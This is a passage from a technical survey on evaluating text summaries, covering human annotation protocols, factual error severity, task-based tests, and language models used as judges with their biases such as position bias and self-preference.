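| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Write assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, yet crowd workers found the fewest in them. Each of the researchers' percentages is based on only about 50 to 60 answers, and they acknowledge that their own judgments aren't strictly unbiased. Even so, the opposite trends are a good reason not to rely on an annotator's general impression of accuracy. Overall quality scores made the problem worse, because a false statement lowered them much less than a refusal to answer did.

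A protocol can reduce this effect by having annotators check one statement at a time and point to the passage that supports it, but this takes longer. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.60 for checking a pair of answers for errors, twice what they paid for an overall rating.

### Faithfulness and factuality

An annotator can check faithfulness with the source alone, but may need an encyclopedia or a search engine to check factuality. Choosing to measure one rather than the other can reverse a result, as Liu and colleagues found with four programs that split summaries into claims and calculate what share of the claims the evidence supports.

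When the programs could consult only the source, human summaries of research papers scored 0.69, while the models' summaries averaged 0.74. When the programs could also search the web, the human summaries scored higher. For the other four kinds of material, human summaries scored higher under both methods. The human summaries of research papers were news articles for the general public, whose writers, Liu and colleagues explain, often add accurate background that the paper doesn't contain.

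This explanation is plausible, but the web search may have given the human summaries an unfair advantage. The news articles that served as summaries had been published, so a search could return the same article as evidence for its own claims. The four programs also weren't independent, because they all used GPT-5.4 to split and check the claims.

A human protocol can avoid the ambiguity by asking two questions in order: does the source support this statement, and if not, is it true? An annotator can then place each statement in one of four groups:

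- supported by the source
- contradicted by the source
- not in the source but true
- not in the source and either false or impossible to verify

Whether the third group counts as a fault depends on the instructions. Liu and colleagues forbade the models to add information in four of their five prompts, but in the prompt for research papers they asked the models to explain technical terms. But the annotators' definition of faithfulness included claims they could verify elsewhere, so it partly measured what this report calls factuality.

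### What a summary leaves out

Checking a summary's statements can't reveal what is missing, and people find it hard to agree on which omissions matter. In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues, 2022), five family doctors reviewed notes of the same medical consultations. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.54 for the number of incorrect statements but 0.37 for the number of omissions. Some doctors wrote down nearly everything, and others recorded only the most important facts.

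*Consultation Checklists* (2022) proposes listing every fact from the consultation before anyone evaluates a note. Clinicians who independently built such lists agreed well with one another. Automatic metrics also matched human judgments better when they compared notes with the list rather than with the original clinician's note.

A list of facts still needs to show how important each one is. The Pyramid method gives more weight to facts that more writers include, which works well for news. In medicine, a rare but dangerous side effect may be essential even if most writers leave it out. Negative findings can matter too. In Moramarco and colleagues' study, doctors complained when notes didn't record that a patient had no fever or no shortness of breath, because a later reader can't tell whether the doctor asked.

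### Conclusions that are too broad

A summary can get every name and number right and still claim more than its source. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for three changes in 4,900 summaries of scientific texts by ten models:

- from a statement about a limited group to one about a whole category, such as from "patients in the trial" to "patients"
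- from the past tense to the present, such as from "reduced" to "reduces"
- from a description to a recommendation, such as from "was effective" to "should be used"

One source reported that two weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A model's summary called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for these patients. The summary omitted the doses, the period and the comparison with a placebo, and added a general claim of safety.

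The table shows the percentage of 100 medical abstracts, and of their summaries, that contain at least one of these broad conclusions. The second column is for a prompt that told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Text | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
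| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made three of these four models worse. All four are now obsolete, so the percentages don't describe current models, but they show how common such a fault can be in fluent summaries.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models' summaries of 100 medical articles with expert summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, and reported that the models' summaries were nearly five times more likely to contain broad conclusions. That figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference in probability when the outcome is common. For example, the odds ratio for LLaMA 3.3 against the original abstracts was 39, but the percentages in the table differ by a factor of about 4.5.

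Peters and Chin-Yee's test also counts changes that many readers would accept. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of one kind of irregular heartbeat, and the summary changed "did not" to "does not." They didn't assess whether the evidence justified the broader wording. A protocol could use their three changes to find suspicious sentences, then ask an expert whether each sentence would mislead the intended reader.

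### How serious an error is

A simple count of errors doesn't show how serious each one is. When Liu and colleagues asked the five models to write abstracts of their own paper, they found eight errors. Claude's abstract said the linguistic analysis used eight measures instead of seven, which would matter to few readers. GPT's abstract named Claude as the model closest to human writers, when the paper names GPT.

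Even a judgment that something is an error can be doubtful. A Gemini-generated abstract included the claim that letting models judge their own summaries raised their scores mainly on informativeness and faithfulness. Liu and colleagues listed this as a reversal of their finding, which they describe as an effect on coherence and conciseness. But in their table, the human lead shrinks most on faithfulness, by an average of 0.14 points, compared with 0.06 to 0.08 for the other qualities. The claim was therefore wrong about informativeness but defensible on faithfulness.

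Medical studies have gone furthest in grading the severity of errors. Asgari and colleagues examined 12,999 sentences from clinical notes written by language models. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that 1.47% of the sentences contained invented content, and that 44% of these cases could have affected a patient's diagnosis or treatment. If errors occurred independently, about a quarter of 20-sentence notes would contain invented content, and about one in eight would contain invented content that could affect diagnosis or treatment. If errors cluster in a few notes, fewer notes would be affected.

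A Japanese hospital used similar categories to review discharge summaries. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* lists 19 hallucinations, ten of them major. Five of the six fabrications were major, compared with five of the 12 errors of context. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the type of error may help predict its severity.

Evaluators can learn little about these rare, serious cases from average quality. *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review of AI in hospitals, describes a trial in which the typical user changed only 9% of a note's text. Yet 5.3% of the 356 notes contained an error that could have caused serious or imminent harm if left uncorrected.

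### Who the summary is for

The best summary for a specialist may be a poor one for a patient. *Know Your Audience* (2024) had readers rate machine-written summaries of low, medium and high complexity on how well they felt they understood them. Among readers least familiar with the topic, the simplest version had a large advantage of 1.10 over the most complex one. Across all readers, the advantage was only 0.32. Among the two most familiar groups, the differences slightly favored the complex version but could easily have been due to chance. Recruiting only experts would therefore have hidden the benefit of simplifying the text.

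Language models may not write simply unless the task requires it. *Not too long do read* (2025) applied seven readability formulas to very short summaries of research papers. The models' summaries scored as harder to read than the papers' abstracts, while summaries by human researchers scored as slightly easier. These formulas mostly measure word and sentence length, so they can't show whether anyone understood the text.

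Simplifying a summary can also make it less accurate. *FactPICO* (2024) checked whether plain-language summaries of medical research accurately described each of several elements, such as the patients, the treatment and the outcome. GPT-4 and Llama-2 wrote simpler summaries than Alpaca but added more false information. An evaluation that measured only readability or only factuality would have missed this trade-off.

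Researchers therefore need to specify the reader before they write instructions for annotators. Published standards offer limited help. According to *ReLay* (2026), only 5.1% of leading health journals give written instructions for plain-language summaries, and those instructions vary considerably. Medical writers also spend an average of more than 165 minutes on each summary.

### Testing whether people can use the summary

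Instead of asking whether a summary is good, researchers can give people a task and measure how well the summary helps them do it. This is called task-based or extrinsic evaluation. Pu, Gao and Wan (2023), in *Is Summary Useful or Not?*, used three tasks:

- answering questions about a news article
- choosing topic labels for an article
- rating how similar two articles are

Participants worked from the full text, a human summary or a summary by one of eight systems. A website recorded their answers and how long they took. The researchers rotated the material among ten people so that nobody saw two versions of the same article, since the first would have helped with the second. For example, one person read articles 10 to 19 in full, human summaries of articles 20 to 29 and BART's summaries of articles 30 to 39. Everyone read the same number of texts from each source, so a fast or careless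 reader affected all the systems about equally.

Summaries helped more with labeling and comparing articles than with answering questions, which often depended on details that the summaries left out. Systems trained on summarization examples ranked similarly in all three tasks. Summaries from models that worked from instructions alone, such as GPT-3, were relatively more useful for labeling and comparison because they were more general.

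The choice of questions can bias such a test. Pu and colleagues wrote one set from the reference summaries and another from the full articles. Questions based on the reference favor any summary that resembles it, which is also the main weakness of ROUGE. Writing questions from the article avoids this bias, but someone still has to decide which content is worth asking about.

Editing is a more natural task when a professional has to approve the text. Moramarco and colleagues had five family doctors listen to 57 mock consultations, each about ten minutes long. For every consultation, the doctors corrected five notes, four written by BART-based language models and one by the doctor who had conducted the consultation. The evaluators didn't know that a human had written any of the notes. Software timed the corrections, and the doctors then listed incorrect statements and omissions, marking those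 that could lead to legal liability as critical.

| Average per note | Human notes | Generated notes |
|---|---|---|
| Time to read and correct | 96.5 seconds | 136.4 seconds |
| Incorrect statements | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| Omissions | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| Length | 16.9 sentences | 21.5 sentences |

Correction time correlated at 0.80 with the total number of errors and omissions. It also has practical meaning, because a note that takes longer to correct than to write isn't worth generating. An earlier trial, *A preliminary study on evaluating Consultation Notes with Post-Editing* (Moramarco, Savkov and colleagues, 2021), found that correcting a generated note was faster than writing one from scratch.

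However, correction time doesn't measure how dangerous an error is. A doctor can correct "no chest pain" to "chest pain" in a second but may need a minute to add several trivial details. An evaluator who overlooks an error also finishes sooner, which makes a misleading note look better. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* describes a hospital trial in which the time needed to complete a discharge summary fell from 23 to 10 minutes, yet nine of 11 summaries that staff checked for safety contained at least one error. Studies that measure time saved should separately check for errors that the user missed.

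The method also takes a lot of time. Each of the five doctors worked for about 30 hours, or a little over six minutes per note including listening. The human notes provided a check on the evaluators. A senior clinician re-examined two of these notes and found two real errors in the first. In the second, the supposed errors were reasonable medical conclusions that the patient hadn't stated.

### A protocol for one case

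Suppose a health charity wants to choose between two models for summarizing clinical trials. The readers are patients with no medical training who want to know what to ask their doctor. The charity has each model write a 150-word summary of each of the same 100 trial reports. The table gives one possible protocol, with rough time estimates.

| Step | What it measures | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Before seeing any summary, two clinicians list the facts a patient needs from each report and settle which are essential (20 minutes each) | The standard for omissions | 67 clinician hours |
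| 2. One clinician compares each summary with the list and the report, and marks omissions, unsupported statements and conclusions that are too broad. The clinician looks up additions elsewhere and grades every fault as major or minor (12 minutes) | Content, faithfulness, factuality and severity | 40 clinician hours |
| 3. A second clinician repeats step 2 for 40 summaries | Agreement | 8 clinician hours |
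| 4. Patients read a summary or the report's own abstract and answer four questions based on the essential facts (two patients per text, 5 minutes each) | Whether the summary helps its readers | 50 patient hours |
| 5. The same patients rate how clear the text was (1 minute) | Clarity | 10 patient hours |

Suppose a six-month trial in adults over 65 finds that 30% of those who took a drug fell, compared with 40% of those who took a placebo, but that more people on the drug fainted. One model produces the summary "This drug safely prevents falls." The other produces "Over six months, 30% of older adults on this drug fell, compared with 40% on a dummy pill. More of them fainted."

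Many readers would find the first summary clearer, and its confident tone might also lead them to rate it as more accurate. In step 2, the clinician would mark "safely" as a major error and "prevents falls" as too broad, and would note that the summary leaves out the age group and the size of the effect. In step 4, evaluators could ask readers whether the trial had tested the drug in people under 65, with "the text doesn't say" as a possible answer. The responses would show whether the broad wording misled anyone.

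The clinicians' 115 hours would make up most of the cost, at £9,200 assuming £80 an hour. The patients' 60 hours would cost about £780 at £13 an hour, roughly the rate Hosking and colleagues paid. The charity could reuse the lists of facts, so testing another model would take about 20 clinician hours plus a check on agreement.

With 100 reports, the study could probably detect a difference of about 0.07 in the share of essential facts that the two models include, if the differences vary from report to report as much as in the earlier example of statistical power. It would be much worse at detecting rare errors. If 5% of one model's summaries and 10% of the other's contained a major error, the study would have about a one in four chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If it found no major errors in 100 summaries by one model, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. To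 show with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, clinicians would need to check 300 summaries and find no major errors.

The charity should also decide before the study how many major errors it will tolerate. It can then reject any model that exceeds the limit and compare the rest on essential facts and patients' answers. If it averaged all the results into one score, clear writing could offset a dangerous mistake.

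This protocol would suit few other purposes. A news editor has little use for a clinician's list of facts, and a doctor reading a consultation note may need technical terms that a patient would struggle with. Pu and colleagues' three tasks show that even the ranking of systems can depend on what people do with the summaries. But a protocol that covered every need would be unworkable. Moramarco and colleagues cite a study in which three experts had to rate clinical notes on 30 criteria and found the scale too difficult and detailed to use.

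Much of the procedure can still carry over. A news organization could have editors list the essential facts, treat a false accusation as a major error and ask readers what happened. Researchers would at least have to say who the summary is for and why they chose the qualities they measured. Only about half of the papers examined in *Illusions of the Gold Standard* did so. But scores from evaluations with different readers and tasks wouldn't be comparable, so researchers would lose the shared scale that made ROUGE convenient for tracking progress across the field.

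## Language models as judges of summaries

In the health charity's study, clinicians would need about 115 hours to evaluate 200 summaries. A large language model can rate that many for a small fraction of the cost, and it doesn't need a reference summary. Whether an LLM judge can replace human raters depends on how closely its ratings match theirs and whether it repeats the same errors.

### From a prompt to a score

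Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, described a procedure that researchers still follow. To rate a summary's coherence:

1. A researcher writes a prompt that explains the task and defines coherence on a scale from 1 to 5.
2. The model expands this into a short list of steps, such as identifying the article's main points and checking whether the summary presents them in a logical order.
3. A program gives the model the prompt, the steps, the article and the summary, followed by a form with a blank space for the score.
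4. The model assigns a probability to every token that could fill the blank, and the program reads off the probabilities of "1" to "5".

The score is the average of the five ratings, weighted by their probabilities:

score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + 3 × p(3) + 4 × p(4) + 5 × p(5)

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.02, 0.08, 0.50, 0.35 and 0.05 to the ratings 1 to 5 for one summary. The score is the average rating weighted by these probabilities, 0.02 + 0.16 + 1.50 + 1.40 + 0.25 = 3.33. For a second summary the probabilities are 0.04, 0.35, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.01, which gives 2.69. Using only the most probable rating would give both summaries a 3. Liu, Iter and colleagues found that models often give most summaries the same whole number, and averaging the probabilities separates these ties. GPT-4's probabilities weren't available at the time, so they had it answer 20 times and used the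 share of each rating instead.

On SummEval, GPT-4's scores had an average summary-level Spearman correlation of 0.51 with human ratings, compared with 0.19 for ROUGE-1. The best earlier metric, a smaller model called UniEval, reached 0.47, and GPT-3.5 reached 0.40 with the same procedure as GPT-4. Leaving out the list of steps and using whole-number ratings each lowered GPT-4's figure to 0.50, so most of the improvement came from using a better model.

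The choice of model mattered even more for faithfulness. On XSum summaries that people had checked for unsupported content, the Pearson correlation with their judgments was 0.10 for ROUGE-2, 0.21 for GPT-3.5 and 0.56 for GPT-4. These models are now obsolete, but the results explain why researchers adopted LLM judges so quickly.

A language model can also compare two summaries of an article and choose the better one. This has the same advantages and drawbacks as human comparison, and the result can also depend on which summary comes first.

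### Agreement with experts

In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested two open-weight judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, each with about 27 billion parameters. The judges rated SummEval's 1,600 summaries using G-Eval's formula. The researchers rounded each score to a whole number and compared it with the median of the three experts' ratings.

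The table shows Krippendorff's alpha on 320 of the summaries. For comparison, the last column shows how well each expert agreed, on average, with the median of the other two across all 1,600 summaries.

| Quality | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5 | One expert against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Consistency | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | −0.11 | 0.57 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.42 |

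Both judges agreed with the experts on relevance at least as well as the experts agreed with one another. The comparison slightly favors the judges, because the median of three ratings is less noisy than the median of two. Both judges were clearly below the experts' level of agreement on consistency, or faithfulness.

Although alpha was negative for fluency, both judges ranked the summaries somewhat better than chance. Before rounding, their fluency scores had a Kendall's tau of 0.25 and 0.30 with the experts' ratings. The experts' median was 5, the highest rating, for 86% of the summaries. Gemma 3 gave the same rating as the experts for only 13% of the summaries and Qwen 3.5 for 25%, and when their ratings differed, they were usually too low. This lowers alpha even if the order is right. A judge that always gave two points less than the experts would rank the summaries perfectly and still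 have a poor alpha.

The instructions may partly explain the judges' harsh scores. They told the judges to look for formatting problems and capitalization errors, and SummEval's summaries are entirely in lowercase, which the experts evidently ignored. A team could still use such a harsh judge to rank systems, but not to reject every summary scoring below 4.

SummEval's crowd workers hardly agreed with the experts, and did worse than either judge on every quality except fluency, where their alpha of −0.39 was about the same as Gemma 3's. Unlike the crowd workers, the judges distinguished between the four qualities about as sharply as the experts did, but they grouped the qualities differently. Gemma 3's ratings for coherence and fluency tended to rise and fall together, while the experts' did not.

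### What the judges' activations reveal

A judge may give an inaccurate score because it failed to detect a problem or because it detected the problem but didn't reflect it in the score. To investigate, Haldar and colleagues recorded the judges' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They took these from a layer close to the output, at the end of the prompt, just before the judge gave its rating.

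Individual activations are hard to interpret because each one responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates the activations into thousands of "features", only a few of which are active at once. They kept the features that were active unusually often either for summaries the experts had rated highly or for those they had rated poorly. This left 42 to 87 features for each quality and judge.

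They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on 1,280 summaries to predict the experts' ratings from these features, and tested it on the other 320. The table compares the probe's alpha with that of the judge's own score.

| Quality | Gemma 3: score | Gemma 3: probe | Qwen 3.5: score | Qwen 3.5: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Consistency | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
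| Fluency | −0.42 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The probe did better in seven of the eight cases, although the differences for relevance are small and could be due to chance. The probe had been trained on 1,280 expert ratings, while the judge had been given none. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers trained another classifier on the same ratings, using only the judge's probabilities for the five scores as input. On fluency, this raised alpha to 0.38 for Gemma 3 and 0.39 for Qwen 3.5. Most of the apparent failure on fluency therefore came from how the judge used the scale, which a team could correct with some expert ratings. The probes on the activations still did better, so some useful information seems to be lost before the judge gives its score.

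This doesn't prove that the judges "knew" the right answer, because a probe can predict the experts' ratings from information in the activations that the judge doesn't use when it chooses a score. Most of the automatically generated descriptions of Gemma 3's selected features had nothing to do with summary quality, and many concerned numbers or computer code. The training and test summaries also shared articles and summarization systems, so a probe might have learned to recognize a system's style rather than the quality of its writing. A separate classifier that used only surface properties, such as length and punctuation, had an alpha of at most 0.14, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

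Haldar and colleagues recommend using probes to diagnose a judge, not to replace its score. Probing requires access to the model's activations, so outsiders can't use it on models that companies offer only as a service.

### Where people and models have difficulty

Two groups of judges can agree overall on which summaries are good but find different summaries hard to judge. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had 17 small open-weight models (0.8 to 14 billion parameters) rate the SummEval summaries.

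The researchers analyzed the ratings with a Rasch model, a statistical method from educational testing that separates the quality of a piece of work from the strictness of whoever graded it:

log-odds of a rating of c + 1 rather than c = summary's quality − rater's severity − criterion's severity − threshold for c

Suppose a summary's quality is 1.5, the rater's severity is 0.5, the criterion's severity is 0.2 and the threshold between ratings of 3 and 4 is 0.3. The log-odds are 0.5, so this rater is about 1.6 times as likely to give a 4 as a 3.

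The researchers used the fitted model to calculate an expected rating from each rater. They defined a case's "residual hardness" as the average distance between the actual and expected ratings. For example, if the expected ratings from three raters are 4.2, 4.0 and 3.8 and their actual ratings are 4, 5 and 2, the distances are 0.2, 1.0 and 1.8, and the residual hardness is 1.0.

They did this separately for the 17 models and for SummEval's eight human raters. The two groups' estimates of summary quality had a Spearman correlation of 0.37, but their hardness values correlated at only 0.09. With only the three experts and the seven largest models, the correlation rose to 0.69 for quality but stayed at 0.09 for hardness. Much of the weak agreement on quality therefore came from the crowd workers and the smallest models.

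Models and people differed most on faithfulness and coherence. The researchers called a case hard for a group if it was above that group's median. For faithfulness, 75% of ratings were hard for the models and 51% for people. For coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%. Small models may struggle to check many details against a long article, and people may disagree about what makes a text well organized.

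But residual hardness can reflect more than difficulty. The Rasch model gives each summary a single quality value that covers all four criteria. If a summary is faithful but badly organized, every judge should rate it high on one criterion and low on another. Both ratings may be far from the Rasch model's predictions, even if all the judges are right. Cong and colleagues warn that the measure can reflect poor model fit as well as disagreement. The hardness of each case is also based on fewer ratings than a summary's overall quality, and the extra noise would lower the correlation.

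The researchers tried to predict which cases would be easy for people but hard for models, using simple properties such as length and the number of digits. If a team could do this reliably, it could send those cases to human annotators. Given one such case and one other, their classifier would identify it about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is probably too weak to decide which summaries people can skip, but it could help a team choose which to check first.

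### The order of the summaries

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, had nine models with up to about 12 billion parameters compare human and machine summaries. Each model judged every pair twice, once in each order. If it picked the first summary both times, it was choosing by position. The smaller models tended to favor the summary shown first, and the larger ones tended to favor the summary shown last. This position bias was stronger when the two summaries were similar.

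The usual remedy is to count a win only if the judge picks the same summary in both orders, and to call anything else a tie. This doubles the number of judgments needed. The remaining wins may still be meaningless, because a judge choosing at random would pick the same summary twice half the time. A large number of ties suggests that the judge can't tell the summaries apart.

### Self-preference

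If a company uses its own model to judge its summarizer, the model may give higher scores to writing that resembles its own. In the *G-EVAL* study, Liu, Iter and colleagues used GPT-4 to rate news summaries that Zhang and colleagues had collected from freelance writers and GPT-3.5. GPT-4 gave GPT-3.5's summaries higher average scores, even for articles where people preferred the writer's summary.

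Two facts weaken that result. The annotators in Zhang and colleagues' study agreed with one another little more than chance would predict, so their preferences are a poor guide to which summary was better. GPT-4 was also judging a related model's output, not its own.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), by Panickssery and colleagues, tested whether models favor their own summaries because they recognize them. The researchers used a small amount of extra training to change how well models recognized their own summaries. The better a model recognized its summaries, the more it favored them, and the relationship was roughly linear. This is more informative than a high score alone, which might only mean that the model writes well. The researchers describe the result as initial evidence that recognition causes the preference.

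Metrics that don't prompt a model for a rating can also favor summaries by the model they are built on. BARTScore, for example, scores a summary by the probability that the language model BART assigns to its words. *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (Liu, Moosavi and Lin, 2023) tested 20 such metrics, built on several families of models, on 500 articles each from CNN/Daily Mail and XSum. The metrics tended to give higher scores to summaries by their own underlying model, especially when the version that wrote the summary had the same size and training as the version that scored it. The effect was much stronger when the metric compared the summary with the article instead of with a reference summary.

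A metric such as BARTScore, which scores text by the probability a language model assigns to it, almost inevitably favors that model's own summaries, because the model generates words to which it assigns high probability. A prompted judge doesn't have this built-in circularity, so the results for BARTScore don't show how biased such a judge is. Some of the metrics also favored longer summaries, which can look like self-preference if a model tends to write at length.

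Newer models still favor their own summaries. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, the human writers' lead shrank slightly when the models could also judge their own work. The simplest remedy is to exclude a model from judging its own summaries and, preferably, those of closely related models. Using several judges from different companies also helps, but only with preferences that the judges don't share.

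### Preference for summaries unlike the human one

Judges might favor machine-written text in general. Fang and colleagues collected more than 94,000 judgments to see how this depends on the similarity between the two summaries. They used articles from CNN/Daily Mail and WikiSum, kept only those with a human summary of 95 to 105 words, and asked the models for summaries of about 100 words so that length would have little influence.

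The researchers measured similarity by averaging four word-overlap scores, two from ROUGE and two from BLEU. Summaries that models wrote from the articles never scored above 0.55, so they also had models rephrase the human summaries while keeping many of the long phrases.

None of the judges chose the human summary often. All but the smallest judge preferred the machine summary more often when it overlapped less with the human one. As overlap increased, the judges produced more ties. Mistral, for example, chose the machine summary less than a quarter of the time when the similarity was above 0.5.

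Fang and colleagues call this "overlap bias", but no people rated the same pairs, so their experiment can't show that the judges were wrong. CNN/Daily Mail's references are bullet points, and people also tend to rate them below good machine summaries. A summary that differs more from a choppy reference may be better, and a tie is a sensible answer when two texts are nearly the same. The evidence for a bias is stronger where judges also preferred summaries by a model with only 1 billion parameters, though even those summaries may read more smoothly than bullet points.

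The finding may not apply to larger models. The five models in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* usually chose the human summary when they served as judges. Those human summaries were also better than typical news references, so the two studies differ in more than the size of the judges. A team that uses an LLM judge to compare human and machine summaries should have annotators judge some of the same pairs and check whether the LLM chooses the human summary about as often as they do.

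### Testing whether a judge can replace an annotator

People disagree with each other about summaries, so a researcher can't tell from a correlation of 0.5 whether a model is a good enough judge. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes testing whether the model agrees with a group of annotators about as well as one of those annotators does. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

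The researchers leave out each annotator in turn and measure how far that annotator's rating and the model's are from the other two annotators' ratings, using the root-mean-square difference. Suppose the annotator they leave out gave a summary a 3, the other two gave it a 4 and a 5, and the model gave it a 4. The model's distance is √((0² + 1²)/2) = 0.71, and the annotator's is √((1² + 2²)/2) = 1.58, so the model is closer for this summary.

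They repeat this for every item and calculate two shares:

- m, the share of items on which the model is at least as close as the annotator
- a, the share on which the annotator is at least as close as the model

The model "wins" against this annotator if m is significantly greater than a − ε. The allowance ε accounts for the model's lower cost, and the researchers set it to 0.1 for crowd workers and 0.2 for experts. If m is 0.70 and an expert's a is 0.75, the model did slightly worse than the expert but can still win, because 0.70 is well above 0.75 − 0.2 = 0.55. The model passes the test if it wins against at least half of the annotators, after a correction for testing several at once.

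None of the six models in the study, which included GPT-4o, passed on SummEval when given only the instructions. Two passed when the prompt also included four examples with human ratings. Calderon and colleagues think the examples helped the models use the scale as people do, which fits the later finding that the main problem with the judges' fluency scores was that they were too low. Most of the models passed on coherence and relevance but failed on consistency and fluency, so a pass on one quality is no reason to trust a judge on another.

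SummEval also exposed a weakness in the test's measure of closeness. Mistral's ratings had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts', compared with 0.54 for GPT-4o's, yet Mistral did better by this measure. Calderon and colleagues partly blame the uneven ratings, and they offer a version of the test that corrects for this. When experts give most summaries a 5, a judge that gives nearly everything a high score will usually be close to them, even if it can't pick out the bad summaries.

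The test requires the same annotators to rate all the items, which is often impractical. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed this requirement. Their program repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human ratings for each, then replaces one of the three with the model's rating. It calculates alpha with and without the replacement. The model passes if, in at least about 95% of the samples, alpha doesn't fall by more than this margin:

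margin = 0.1 × (1 − alpha among people)

The human raters' alpha on SummEval was 0.60, so the margin was 0.04. The table shows the average alpha after each model's rating replaced one human rating.

| Judge | Alpha with one rating replaced |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.61 |
| *Three people* | *0.60* |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.52 |
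| Gemma 3 (12B) | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.28 |

Replacing a person with Gemini 3.1 Pro made the group more consistent, while replacing one with either of the GPT models lowered alpha by more than the margin. The choice of judge therefore matters a lot, even among models from 2026. Across 201 combinations of judges and datasets, most of them unrelated to summarization, 35% passed with a standard prompt. When each combination used the best of up to five kinds of prompt, 47% passed, though some of that increase may be luck because each judge had several chances.

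The correct answers were known for one dataset, which consisted of images. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works when most people are right. Omar and colleagues recommend using it only if the human alpha is at least 0.2, because in their simulations even random ratings could pass when human agreement was very low.

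Passing either test doesn't mean that one model can replace a group of annotators. Both tests compare ratings of individual items, while researchers usually want to know which system is better. Steen and Markert's warning about studies in which three people judge everything applies even more to a study with a single LLM judge, which is like a study with only one annotator.

### Old summaries and imperfect ratings

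Nearly all the evidence on how well these judges agree with people comes from SummEval, whose systems date from 2017 to 2019. Some of their summaries repeat words or credit one footballer with another's actions. A judge that detects such errors may still fail to identify the better of two fluent summaries by current models, where the only fault might be a missing qualification. A wide range of quality also inflates a judge's correlation with human ratings, as it does for ROUGE. SummEval has been public for years, and Calderon and colleagues point out that models may have seen its ratings during training.

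Old data can also make a judge look worse than it is. Current models don't write entirely in lowercase, so the judges' harshness about fluency might largely disappear on new summaries. The solution in either case is to test the judge on a sample of the summaries it will evaluate. If about 100 items are enough, as both replacement tests suggest, most projects can afford this.

The human ratings themselves may be wrong. *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (2023) warned that a judge's measured performance can depend on how researchers created the ratings. If annotators relied heavily on a reference, a judge that reads only the article may appear to fail because it correctly applies different criteria. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, GPT-3 received opposite rankings under different protocols, so a judge that agreed with one ranking would disagree with the other.

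Making a judge agree more with people doesn't always improve it either. Sadeghi, Milios and Rudzicz (2025), in *Exploring the features used for summary evaluation by Human and GPT*, looked for measurable properties of summaries, such as readability, that tracked people's ratings. When they told GPT models to use these properties, the models' ratings agreed better with people's. But if annotators reward a property for a bad reason, a judge that matches them will reward it too. For example, a judge that agreed perfectly with Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers would overlook the same mistakes in confidently worded answers.

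A replacement test can't detect this. Suppose a summary says that a court accepted an appeal when it had rejected it, and three hurried annotators all give it a 5 for faithfulness. The test rewards a judge that also gives it a 5 and penalizes one that gives it a 1 because of the error. To tell these judges apart, researchers need summaries whose errors they already know. They can ask experts to check a small sample line by line, or take accurate summaries and deliberately change a name, a number or a "not", then see whether the judge lowers its score.

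## Language models that assess and revise their own summaries

Instead of judging other systems' summaries, a language model can judge a summary it has just written and try to improve it. Retkowski recommended exploring "self-evaluation", but the word covers at least three activities:

- estimating the probability that an answer is correct
- writing a criticism of a text
- revising a text repeatedly until the model gives it a high enough score

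A model may be good at one part of assessing and revising its own summary and bad at another. It might correctly flag the summary as probably inaccurate but fail to locate the error, or it might find the sentence containing the error but replace it with one that has a new error.

### Estimating whether an answer is right

Retkowski cited a study by the AI company Anthropic, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), as evidence that models can evaluate themselves. The researchers had a model answer a question, then showed it the answer and asked whether it was (A) true or (B) false. They used the probability that the model assigned to "A" as its estimate of how likely the answer was to be correct. Such estimates are well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers with an estimate of 70% are correct.

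Answers that the largest model rated more than 50% likely to be correct were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general. Its estimates were well calibrated only when the prompt included worked examples. Without them, most estimates were close to 50%. Showing the model five of its own answers to a question before asking about one of them also helped, though less for long answers such as computer programs.

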